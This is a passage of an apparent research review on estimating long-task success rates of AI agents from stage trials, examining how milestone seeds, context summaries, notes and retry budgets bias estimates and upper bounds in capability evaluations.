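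| Follow puzzles through folders | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, nine of the ten intervals contained the complete-run rate. Eight of the ten estimates were too low, which might reflect a small bias, but chance could easily produce that split. Under the looser rule, seven of the ten intervals were entirely below the complete-run rate, and the other three contained it.

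Two of those misses could be due to chance. The upper limits for the marathon and number sequence tasks were within two points of the measured rates, and a rate from 100 runs typically varies by about four points. The gaps for the folder puzzles, the food sales and the freon task are far too large to be due to chance.

### Right answers without the milestones

Lost context can't explain the underestimates, because the agents in the later trials had the full text of the earlier work. Both grading rules also used the same complete runs. Of the 539 runs that failed the strict rule, 121 still ended with the right answer. The milestone method gives no credit for these successes, no matter how many trials the evaluator runs.

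Agents reached the answer by several routes. One task had a step with only 12 possible results, so an agent that had failed the earlier work could still guess correctly one time in 12. In another, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes an agent did the work but didn't submit it or used the wrong format.

Real tasks often allow more freedom in the order of steps than these. When a program has several bugs, an agent can usually fix them in any order. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks required the agent to sign up for an online service before installing software, although either could come first. The Bitcoin wallet task suits the method better, because an agent can hardly create a wallet before downloading the software or generate an address before creating the wallet.

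Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passed. The model wrote several possible next messages, ranked by probability, and an expert chose the first that seemed to make progress. Choosing the message at rank *i* multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so even choosing the top message halved the estimate. Agents completed the doubling task in 96% of runs, but this method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, which is what eight halvings produce.

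### The same milestone from two kinds of seed

Under the strict rule, the success rate of complete runs fell outside the estimate's interval in only one task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to change a simple program, run it, and change it again based on the output. One of 100 complete runs succeeded, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%, and even a 99.99% interval did not reach 1%.

Only seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions poor. Every trial of the second milestone started from one of these solutions. When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%. Because agents passed the first milestone 7% of the time, these estimates imply that they passed the second about 1% to 2% of the time when starting from the model's solutions and about 60% of the time when starting from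 the human's.

The researchers concluded that the poor solutions had lowered the estimate. But the model would also have to work from its own poor solutions in a complete run, so starting from them is correct in principle. The problem may be that there were only seven starting solutions. Suppose that 15% of the model's passing solutions lead to success 60% of the time, and the rest never do. The true rate for the whole task is then about 0.6%, but there is a 32% chance that none of the seven is from that 15%. An interval calculated as if the 100 later trials were independent doesn't account for this, because the trials share seven starting points.

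The 1% figure is also weak evidence about the true rate, since it comes from a single success in 100 runs. There would be a 10% chance of at least one success if the true rate were 0.1%, and a 7% chance of at most one if it were 4.3%. The complete runs therefore can't show which seed gave the better estimate. The roughly fortyfold difference between the two estimates is much stronger evidence that the choice of seed matters.

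The researchers also found in early experiments that human-written solutions could bias results in either direction, so an evaluator can't assume that a good solution always gives a safely high estimate.

### Later experiments that change the seed

Newer coding benchmarks compare how well agents work on code written by human developers with how well they work on code they have built themselves. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. Its score combines how much new behaviour an agent adds with how much existing behaviour it avoids breaking. Frontier models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's original code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

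That drop is larger than the error an evaluator would make by using original code in the milestone method. In that method, a later trial starts only from a state where the earlier milestones are complete, whereas Deng and colleagues' agents carried their failures forward. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones on average, so most of the code they built on was already faulty.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares stages that followed a success with stages that followed a failure. Ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each extended 73 software features through two to ten stages. An agent kept the same session and files throughout, and nobody told it whether a stage had passed. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap was almost as large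 when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

When every earlier stage had passed, the success rate ranged from 66.6% to 77.7% across the second, third and later stages, with no downward trend. This suggests that a longer record did little harm by itself. However, runs that reach the later stages without a failure are more likely to involve easier tasks or stronger agents, which could hide a decline.

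The results also allow a rough check of the product formula. Multiplying a task's stage pass rates, each calculated only from runs that passed every earlier stage, gives the share of runs that passed every stage. Across all 730 runs, that share was 28.1%, compared with 28.5% that passed a final test of the whole feature. The figures are close partly because two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Fourteen runs failed a stage but passed the final test, and about 11 passed every stage but failed the final test.

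Only 2.7% of runs with a failed stage recovered in this way, whereas in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, 22% of the runs that failed the strict rule still reached the right answer. Other routes to success seem to matter much less when the final test depends on the work of every stage.

These benchmarks change the environment and the agent's text together, but the text alone can affect performance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a long, simple task and varied the share of wrong answers in the history. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in large models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared when models could reason before answering, so a flawless human record may help current reasoning models less than it would have helped older ones. A clean record can even be harmful if the environment doesn't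 match it, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* reports for errors removed from an agent's history but not from the environment.

A seed from a more capable solver can also contain part of the next stage's work. *AgentBaton* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model, failed after taking over a task from a stronger model but succeeded when it took over slightly later. By then, the stronger model had usually produced something that ran, tested it and narrowed down what was left to do. The paper selected cases in which the small model eventually succeeded, so these cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that two seeds with the same milestone label can leave different amounts of work.

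The best design would vary who did the earlier work and what text the next agent receives, while keeping each environment fixed. *Handoff Debt* (2026) is close to this design, with 6,120 runs in which three models took over interrupted coding tasks from one another. For all nine pairs of models, agents needed fewer steps with the previous agent's full record than with the repository alone, and notes gave most of the same reduction. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a similar design with cheaper and more capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator could adapt either design by starting the takeover at a milestone and comparing the resulting estimates with complete runs.

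### When every stage trial fails

Evaluators often test models that never pass a milestone. Phuong and colleagues ran each of their two Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", and every run failed. From those failures, they calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that a single complete run would succeed.

A deployed agent could try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two extremes. Under *full reset*, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and retries only the one it failed. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt, so passing four milestones without a failure takes four attempts.

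Their limits on the risk require three conditions:

1. The agent passes the milestones in order. It cannot skip one or reach the goal by another route, and a failure always returns it to a fixed checkpoint.
2. Every attempt uses one unit of the budget, though the agent may stop early.
3. After every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its true success rate in stage trials of that milestone. The history includes the agent's memory and any help from users.

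For "Implement paper", they first calculate how high the success rates could be if 40 trials in a row failed. With the same rate at all four milestones, the highest rate compatible with that record at 97.5% confidence is 8.8%, which would still produce 40 failures in a row 2.5% of the time.

Under full reset, the agent can finish only with four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a run can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth or any later one, which gives *B* − 3 possible endings. Each has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, so the total risk is at most

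(*B* − 3) × 0.00006.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends the limit to 185.

Under full retention, the four successes can come anywhere among the attempts. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% risk limit for 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

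### The transport assumption

The stage trials don't test whether a deployed agent meets these conditions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this untested premise the *transport assumption*, which is that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the rates from every state and history a deployed agent could reach.

The assumption has to hold for every history, because an average can hide a link between stages. Suppose the agent settles on an approach that makes every attempt succeed in 5% of deployments, and every attempt fails in the other 95%. Separate trials of two milestones would each show a 5% success rate. Multiplying those rates would give 0.25%, but the agent would finish both milestones in 5% of deployments.

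Seeds from the agent's own successful runs would reveal this link if they preserved the approach. Every agent that had passed the first milestone would then pass the second, and the product would be the correct 5%. An evaluator could miss the link by starting every second-stage trial from the same human-written solution, or from a summary that omits something a deployed agent would know.

The third condition would be violated if a deployed agent succeeded more often from its accumulated context than from the prepared seed. The routes that Højmark and colleagues observed would violate the first condition. In both cases, the true risk could exceed the limit that the failures seem to support. An evaluator can save states from long runs and test whether agents succeed more often from them, but a sample can't rule out a rare history from which success is much more likely.

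### Notes and repeated attempts

Files and accounts usually remain after a failed attempt, but an agent starting a new session without notes has to rediscover anything that existed only in the context. A progress file can therefore move the agent from a nearly full reset towards full retention of its progress, without making the model more capable.

The effect can be large. The table applies the same model to an agent with four milestones and a 5% chance of success at each attempt.

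| What survives a failure | Chance of finishing in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00004 |
| The first two milestones, once the agent has passed both | 0.00016 |
| Every milestone passed | 0.00103 |

With 100 attempts, an agent that keeps all its progress has about a 74% chance of success, compared with about 0.06% for one that loses it all at each reset. A stage trial that measures only the 5% success rate can't distinguish these two agents.

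The example assumes that the notes always preserve the agent's progress. In practice, an agent may fail to record something or to act on it later, so its chance of success would probably fall between the two extremes.

Notes can also raise the success rate of each attempt, because an agent may learn from failure. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures this improvement over eight successive "lives" in 56 test worlds, with scores from zero to five. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 in the Solo condition, the baseline. In the last four lives, it averaged 4.12 as a chain of agents handing over to one another and 4.57 as one agent with a continuing memory. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained less, averaging 1.30, 1.94 and 2.52 in the same three conditions.

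This kind of improvement violates the third condition if the stage trials start without the earlier lessons. In the four-milestone example, if notes preserve all progress and also raise the success rate per attempt from 5% to 10%, the chance of finishing in ten attempts rises to 1.3%. That is about 300 times the chance for an agent that starts over after every failure.

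## What a stage trial that starts from a summary measures

An agent's chance of passing a stage depends on the environment it finds and the text it reads, and both differ from run to run, so the success rate for a stage is an average over many starting points. A trial that begins from a summary replaces the text the agent would have read at each starting point. It therefore measures an agent that hands off its work at the start of the stage, which may succeed more or less often than the deployed agent.

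### The average behind a success rate

Let *q*(*e*, *c*) be the chance that an agent passes a stage when it begins in environment state *e* with text *c* in its context. Among complete runs that pass all the earlier stages, let *w*(*e*, *c*) be the share that arrive in that state with that text. The rate that the product rule needs is

P(stage | earlier stages) = Σ *w*(*e*, *c*) × *q*(*e*, *c*),

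where the sum covers every combination of state and text.

Suppose 60% of the agents that pass stage two of the billing job found the fault quickly and have a short, clear record. The other 40% made many wrong guesses first, and their records are long and confusing. Agents with a clear record pass stage three 70% of the time, and agents with a confusing one pass 20% of the time. The overall pass rate for stage three is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. An evaluator who used only clear records would measure 70%.

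The shares change from stage to stage, because agents with clear records pass more often. Of the agents that pass stage three, 84% had a clear record at its start (0.42 out of 0.50), so 84% of the seeds for stage four should come from such runs. The evaluator can match these shares on average, without knowing them, by drawing seeds at random from the agent's own runs that passed the previous stage.

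Taking seeds only from runs that later succeeded would inflate the measured pass rate. If the evaluator took stage-three seeds only from runs that had passed stage three, 84% of the seeds would have clear records, and the measured rate would be 62% instead of 50%. Chen and colleagues took every history in CompAct-Bench from a run that had solved the whole task. That suits a comparison of compactors, but it would probably inflate an estimate of how often agents pass a stage.

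When the seeds have the right proportions, each factor in the product equals the conditional probability it stands for, and the product rule is exact. Statisticians use the same idea, called *multilevel splitting*, to estimate the chance of rare events. They simulate many copies of a system, keep the ones that reach a first level on the way to the event, then continue from those and count how many reach the next. According to *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021), multiplying the shares that pass each level gives an unbiased estimate, or one that is right on average over many repetitions. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) states the condition that the samples at each level must follow the distribution of the cases that passed the level before.

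Splitting also requires complete checkpoints. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), whenever a copy reaches a new level, the software stores all the simulator state needed for a restart. It then picks at random from these checkpoints. For an agent, the stored state includes the context.

L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin contrast splitting with *importance sampling*. Splitting restarts the system from promising states without changing how it behaves, while importance sampling changes the probabilities that drive the system and then multiplies each result by a *likelihood ratio* to correct for the change. A summary also changes the agent's behaviour, but a stage trial doesn't correct its results for that change.

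With an open-weight model, an evaluator could try to correct the result by weighting each successful trial by the probability of the model's output given the full history, divided by its probability given the summary. Over thousands of tokens, these weights would vary so widely that one or two trials would probably decide the result. If no trial succeeded, there would be no successes to weight.

### Three deployed agents

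When trials start from a summary, the product of their stage success rates estimates how often an agent would finish the task if it stopped at every stage boundary, had the chosen compactor write a summary, and continued from that summary alone. The product rule is exact for this agent, provided that the starting summaries for each later stage come from sessions that also began with a summary. How well the estimate fits a deployed agent depends on what that agent reads at each stage boundary.

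An agent that keeps its full history reads that record rather than a summary. The error at each stage is the difference between the agent's success rates with the summary and with the record, and it can be positive or negative. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the FRAMES research questions when working from summaries, while GLM-4.5-Air, after training with compaction, did better on software repairs with summaries.

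A trial that starts from a summary gives the right answer when the deployed agent compacts at the same point under the same policy. The compactor, its prompt and any recent messages the harness keeps must match too. Timing is harder to match because most harnesses compact when the history reaches a certain length, regardless of stage. Suppose the billing agent finishes stage two with 90,000 tokens of history, and its harness compacts at 150,000. The deployed agent starts writing the fix with its full record and loses it partway through stage three. A trial that starts stage three from a summary removes the record too early, and may also spare the agent an interruption in the middle of its work. A simpler way to match the deployed agent is to save whatever is in its context when it finishes stage two and start the trial from that, whether or not it includes a summary.

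If an agent also keeps notes, the seed needs to include the notes file and the instruction to read it. An existing file is easy to restore, but it may lack notes that a deployed agent would have written. Some harnesses warn an agent to save important information before compaction, while an evaluator who stops a run at a stage boundary and summarizes it afterwards gives no such warning. The missing notes will usually make the measured success rate too low, though a deployed agent could do worse if its notes contained a false conclusion. Notes can also include lessons from failed attempts, which a trial seeded only from successful attempts would leave out.

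### Which way the error goes

If a summary omits something the next stage needs, the agent may fail or run out of actions while recovering it, so the trial underestimates how well an agent that keeps its history would do. A summary can also be better to work from than a cluttered record, and the trial then overestimates it. Unless the evaluator compares starting from the summary with starting from the full record, they can only guess whether the estimate is too high or too low.

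The estimate is more likely to be too high when an expert writes the summary, because the expert may leave out the agent's mistakes or add hints. For example, a billing agent that reaches stage three on its own may wrongly believe that a second module is also faulty, and the expert's summary may omit that belief. An expert who knows the finished solution might also write that the refund tests are the ones to watch, although nothing in the agent's history pointed to refunds. Requiring every statement in the summary to have a source in that history would remove most such hints, but it would not restore the omitted mistakes.

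A clean summary does not always help the next agent. If an expert corrects the summary but leaves the previous agent's errors in the files, the next agent has no reason to look for those errors.

### How errors multiply

Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 at each of the four stages of the billing job. The first stage needs no summary, so the evaluator measures its success rate correctly. The table shows what happens if summaries change the measured rate at the other three.

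| Measured rate at stages two to four | Estimate for the whole job | Estimate divided by the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108 | 1.73 |

An error of 20% at each later stage halves the estimate if the errors are all downward and raises it by nearly three quarters if they are all upward. The figure of 0.032 could still be correct for an agent that hands over at every stage boundary, but it is wrong as an estimate for an agent that keeps its history.

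Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel when stage rates are multiplied. If the measured rates are 0.4 for stage two and 0.6 for stage three, their product is 0.24, close to the true 0.25. An estimate can therefore agree with complete runs even when the rates for individual stages are wrong.

Because the biases from successive handoffs multiply, an evaluator should also limit how finely they divide a task. By Højmark and colleagues' formula, the first few milestones provide most of the gain in precision, but every further handoff can add bias. If each handoff multiplies the measured success rate by 0.8, the expected estimate is 80% of the true rate with two milestones, 21% with eight and 4% with sixteen. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because an agent may lose less at each handoff when the stages are shorter.

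### What zero successes can rule out

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want an upper limit more than an estimate. If *N* independent trials all fail, the 95% upper limit is the rate *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05.

For ten trials, *p* is 26%. An agent with that success rate would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time.

This limit applies only to the agent that started from the seeds. If the deployed agent could be up to *r* times as successful, its limit is *r* times as high. That limit is 52% if *r* = 2 and over 100% if *r* = 4, in which case the ten failures don't rule out any success rate for the deployed agent.

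The adjustment grows quickly when a task has several stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that ten failures at each of four milestones support a 1% risk limit for 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress. This result depends on the transport assumption. If the deployed agent could be twice as successful at each of the last three milestones, the bound on its risk would be eight times as high, and the same 40 failures would support the 1% limit for 23 attempts.

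An evaluator therefore needs a value for *r*, but can't estimate it from the trials if neither condition produces a success. Suppose an agent fails all ten trials from summaries and all ten from its full history. These results are consistent with a ratio of 1, but they would also occur about 11% of the time if the true success rates were 0.1% with the summary and 20% with the history, a ratio of 200. The ten full-history failures still put an upper limit of 26% on the success rate of an agent that keeps its history, and this limit doesn't depend on *r*.

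Another option is to estimate the ratio on easier tasks, where agents succeed often enough to measure both rates. This assumes that a summary changes the success rate by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. There is reason to doubt that, because success rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large the ratio can be on easy tasks. Suppose agents complete an easy stage 95% of the time with their history and 90% with a summary. The ratio is only 1.06, and it could not have exceeded 1.11. The history nevertheless raises the odds of success from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. If the same change in odds applied to a hard stage that agents pass 1% of the time from summaries, they would pass it 2.1% of the time with their history. An evaluator who used the ratio of 1.06 would then understate the deployed agent's success rate by about half.

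Easy tasks also tend to have shorter histories, with less for a summary to lose, and the effect of the text varies even among similar kinds of tasks. In CompAct-Bench, the success rate with a summary was 0.96 times the rate without any history at the first coding cut and 4.7 times at the last search cut. These ratios compare a summary with no history, not with the full history, but they show how poorly such a factor can carry over from one task or moment to another. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) looked for signs in the agent's earlier record that a compaction would be harmful, and its title describes the effect it found as "modest" and "bounded". Evaluators therefore shouldn't expect to work out *r* by reading the history.

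### A better trial

A better design uses seeds from the agent's own runs. The evaluator runs the agent until it passes the previous stage, and saves the environment and context from every passing run as a possible seed. This takes many runs when agents rarely get that far. If only one run in 20 passes the first half of the task, collecting ten seeds takes about 200 runs. An expert's solution can provide seeds when the agent's own runs produce too few, but the evaluator should report those results separately, since they measure what the agent can do after someone else's work.

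The evaluator starts three kinds of continuation from each seed, all in identical environments. One keeps the full history, one receives a summary, and one has a fresh context. The table gives some invented results and the most likely explanation for each.

| Full history | Summary | Fresh context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | The summary lost what made the history useful |
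| 20% | 40% | 20% | The summary kept what was useful and removed clutter |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | The earlier work misleads the agent, and the summary repeats it |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | The stage is too hard, or the same obstacle blocks all three |

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* points out that an agent continuing from a summary may fail for reasons unrelated to the summary, or may succeed despite a faulty one because it never needed the missing part. The comparison therefore needs repeated continuations from each text. The study used five per text after an agent's first compaction and three after later ones, which is enough for an average over hundreds of compactions but not to judge any single summary.

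The evaluator can't run the full-history arm if the record no longer fits in the context window. The deployed agent can't have its full history then either, so the evaluator has to compare the summary with the other texts the agent might read, such as its latest turns plus a searchable log.

#### Equal budgets

All three arms need the same remaining budget, but a tight limit on actions can still distort the comparison. *CliffCompaction* (2026) measured how compaction changed run length on SWE-bench Verified, using Kimi K2.7 with a 16,000-token limit. Runs with full context averaged 36.7 steps. Every compaction method added steps, from 1.3 for ordinary summaries to more than four for three of the other methods, and agents spent almost all the extra steps reopening files they had already read. If the limit were the length of a typical full-context run, some agents would fail only because they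 were still rereading files.

Ordinary summaries added the fewest steps, but agents that received them also opened fewer new files. The paper suggests that a plausible paraphrase discourages the agent from going back to the source. When a file's contents are visibly missing, the agent has a reason to fetch them again. A short run from a summary can therefore mean either that the summary was good or that the agent relied on it too much.

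The right limit is the budget that the deployed agent would have left at that point. If deployed agents have plenty of time, the evaluator should allow for rereading and record the success rate at several budgets. The evaluator should also tell agents their budget. In a review of ways to measure agents' capabilities, METR notes that an agent may choose its strategy based on how long it expects to work, although nobody knows how large this effect is. A seed from a run with a ten-hour budget may contain a ten-hour plan, and an agent that receives it with one hour left might fail because of that plan.

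#### The strongest plausible context policy

A claim that a model can't do something should account for the best harness a deployer might reasonably use. METR's example guidelines for *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, recommend the best available software around the model, including ways to manage long tasks within its context limit. An evaluator with several versions of the agent should use the best-performing one. In a stage trial, this means trying different summary prompts, notes files and searchable logs on practice tasks, then using the strongest combination in the real test.

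METR's guidelines also affect how evaluators should count failures caused by summaries. If a summary is too terse and omits something important, METR classes the failure as a "tradeoff", which is easy to fix on any particular task but perhaps not on all tasks at once. The evaluator can repair such a failure during the test and continue from there, or improve the agent on practice tasks and count the failures that remain. If a long task requires more information than fits in the context, METR classes the failure as a "real" limitation. A single failed trial may not show which of these happened. Rerunning the trial with the missing fact restored would help, because a success would show that the agent could do the work once it had the information. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

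Training could improve on any policy the evaluator tries. Li and colleagues compared GLM models trained with compaction to ones trained only on full histories. A judge model rated how faithfully their summaries recorded requirements, the current state of the work and past failures. The share of low scores fell from 22.2% to 11.9% with compaction training. On tasks where both models had to compact, the one trained with compaction succeeded 38.10% of the time and the other 28.57%. Those percentages match 8 and 6 successes out of 21, so the difference may be only two tasks. The judge's scores are better evidence than the success rates that a deployer could improve a model's summaries by training it.

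METR also recommends testing the whole evaluation procedure on a reference model whose abilities are known. For stage trials, the evaluator could choose a task that the reference model sometimes completes from start to finish, then check whether the product of the stage success rates is close to the model's success rate on the full task. This would catch a broken seed or a missing tool, but it would not show that the rates also agree on a harder task.

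### The cost of reusing a summary

Trials that start from the same summary share its omissions, so their results tend to agree. Cim and colleagues point out that agents may get different results because they received different summaries of the same history, even if they reasoned equally well. An evaluator who runs every trial from one summary would never see this variation, and one who uses a few summaries would see only some of it.

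Let *N* be the total number of trials, *m* the number run from each summary, and ρ the correlation between the results of trials that share a summary. The trials carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five summaries, ten trials from each and a correlation of 0.3, this is 50/3.7, or about 14. At an average success rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the rates for individual summaries have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. The table applies the same correlation to other ways of arranging 50 trials.

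| Summaries | Trials from each | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 23 |
| 25 | 2 | 38 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

More trials from the same five summaries would never raise the total above 17. Writing another summary usually takes far fewer resources than running another trial of a long stage, so evaluators have little reason to reuse summaries.

Writing more summaries of the same histories helps less if the correlation comes from the histories. Suppose the five summaries describe five different histories. Trial outcomes then vary with the history, the summary and chance. If differences between histories account for 20% of the variance and differences between summaries for 10%, the correlation is again 0.3. Writing ten summaries of each history and running one trial from each raises the equivalent number of independent trials only from 14 to 18.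 Using 25 histories, with one summary of each and two trials per summary, raises it to 38. If histories accounted for 5% of the variance and summaries for 25%, ten summaries of each of the five histories would be equivalent to about 34 independent trials. An evaluator needs several histories and several summaries of each to find out which case applies.

Reusing summaries also raises the upper limit an evaluator can place on the success rate. If all 50 trials fail and the evaluator treats them as independent, the 95% limit is about 6%. Counting them as 14 independent trials raises it to about 19%. This correction is rough, because the true limit depends on how success rates vary between summaries. In the worst case, each summary leads to either certain success or certain failure, so the 50 failures count as five, one per summary, and the limit is 45%.

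AISI warns that conventional analyses often overlook such nested structure and can therefore overstate or understate a model's capabilities. It developed a statistical method called HiBayES to account for this structure. Chen and colleagues used a simpler method to calculate confidence intervals for CompAct-Bench. They averaged the scores within each task and resampled whole tasks, so repeated continuations did not count as separate evidence. This works for an average over 200 tasks, but an evaluator who cares about one dangerous task has no other tasks to resample and must vary the histories and summaries instead.

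### Can failed trials show that a model lacks a capability?

One argument for accepting trials that start from a summary is that a deployed agent will also continue from a shortened text, since a task that takes days will usually outgrow the context window. Complete runs can't replace these trials, because most end before the later stages. The evaluator can also choose the best earlier work, check every line of the summary and add facts that the agent would probably not have found. If agents still fail hundreds of times, they have failed with more help than a deployed agent is likely to get.

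A safety margin can account for some of the remaining doubt. Suppose the evaluator needs to show that a deployed agent passes a stage less than 5% of the time. This takes 59 independent failures by the seeded agent if the deployed agent does no better, 119 if the deployed agent could be twice as successful, and 299 if it could be five times as successful. For short stages, even 299 trials may be practical.

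A claim that a model lacks a capability covers every reasonable way of running the model, but a stage trial that starts from a summary tests only one. An agent that lacks a fact can fail in exactly the same way as one that lacks a skill, and a deployer may be able to supply the fact easily, with a better prompt or a notes file. The margin depends on a ratio that nobody can measure when every trial fails, and an error in that ratio multiplies across the stages. A generous summary doesn't fully solve these problems, because a solution that suits an expert may not suit the way the model works. It also doesn't account for agents that reach the goal without passing the evaluator's stages in order.

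If a trial tests only summaries, the objections are decisive, and the failures support a claim only about one model with one compactor, one prompt and one budget. A broader claim is reasonable if agents also fail when they start from their full histories, from fresh contexts and from an expert's summary, with enough independent seeds to leave a wide margin. Even then, the claim holds only until someone finds a better context policy or trains the model to use one.

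Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If an agent passes a stage starting from a summary of its own earlier work, the model can do that stage from a point it reached by itself, even if the summary lost a lot of information. If it passes only when it starts from an expert's summary, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model could have reached that starting point on its own.
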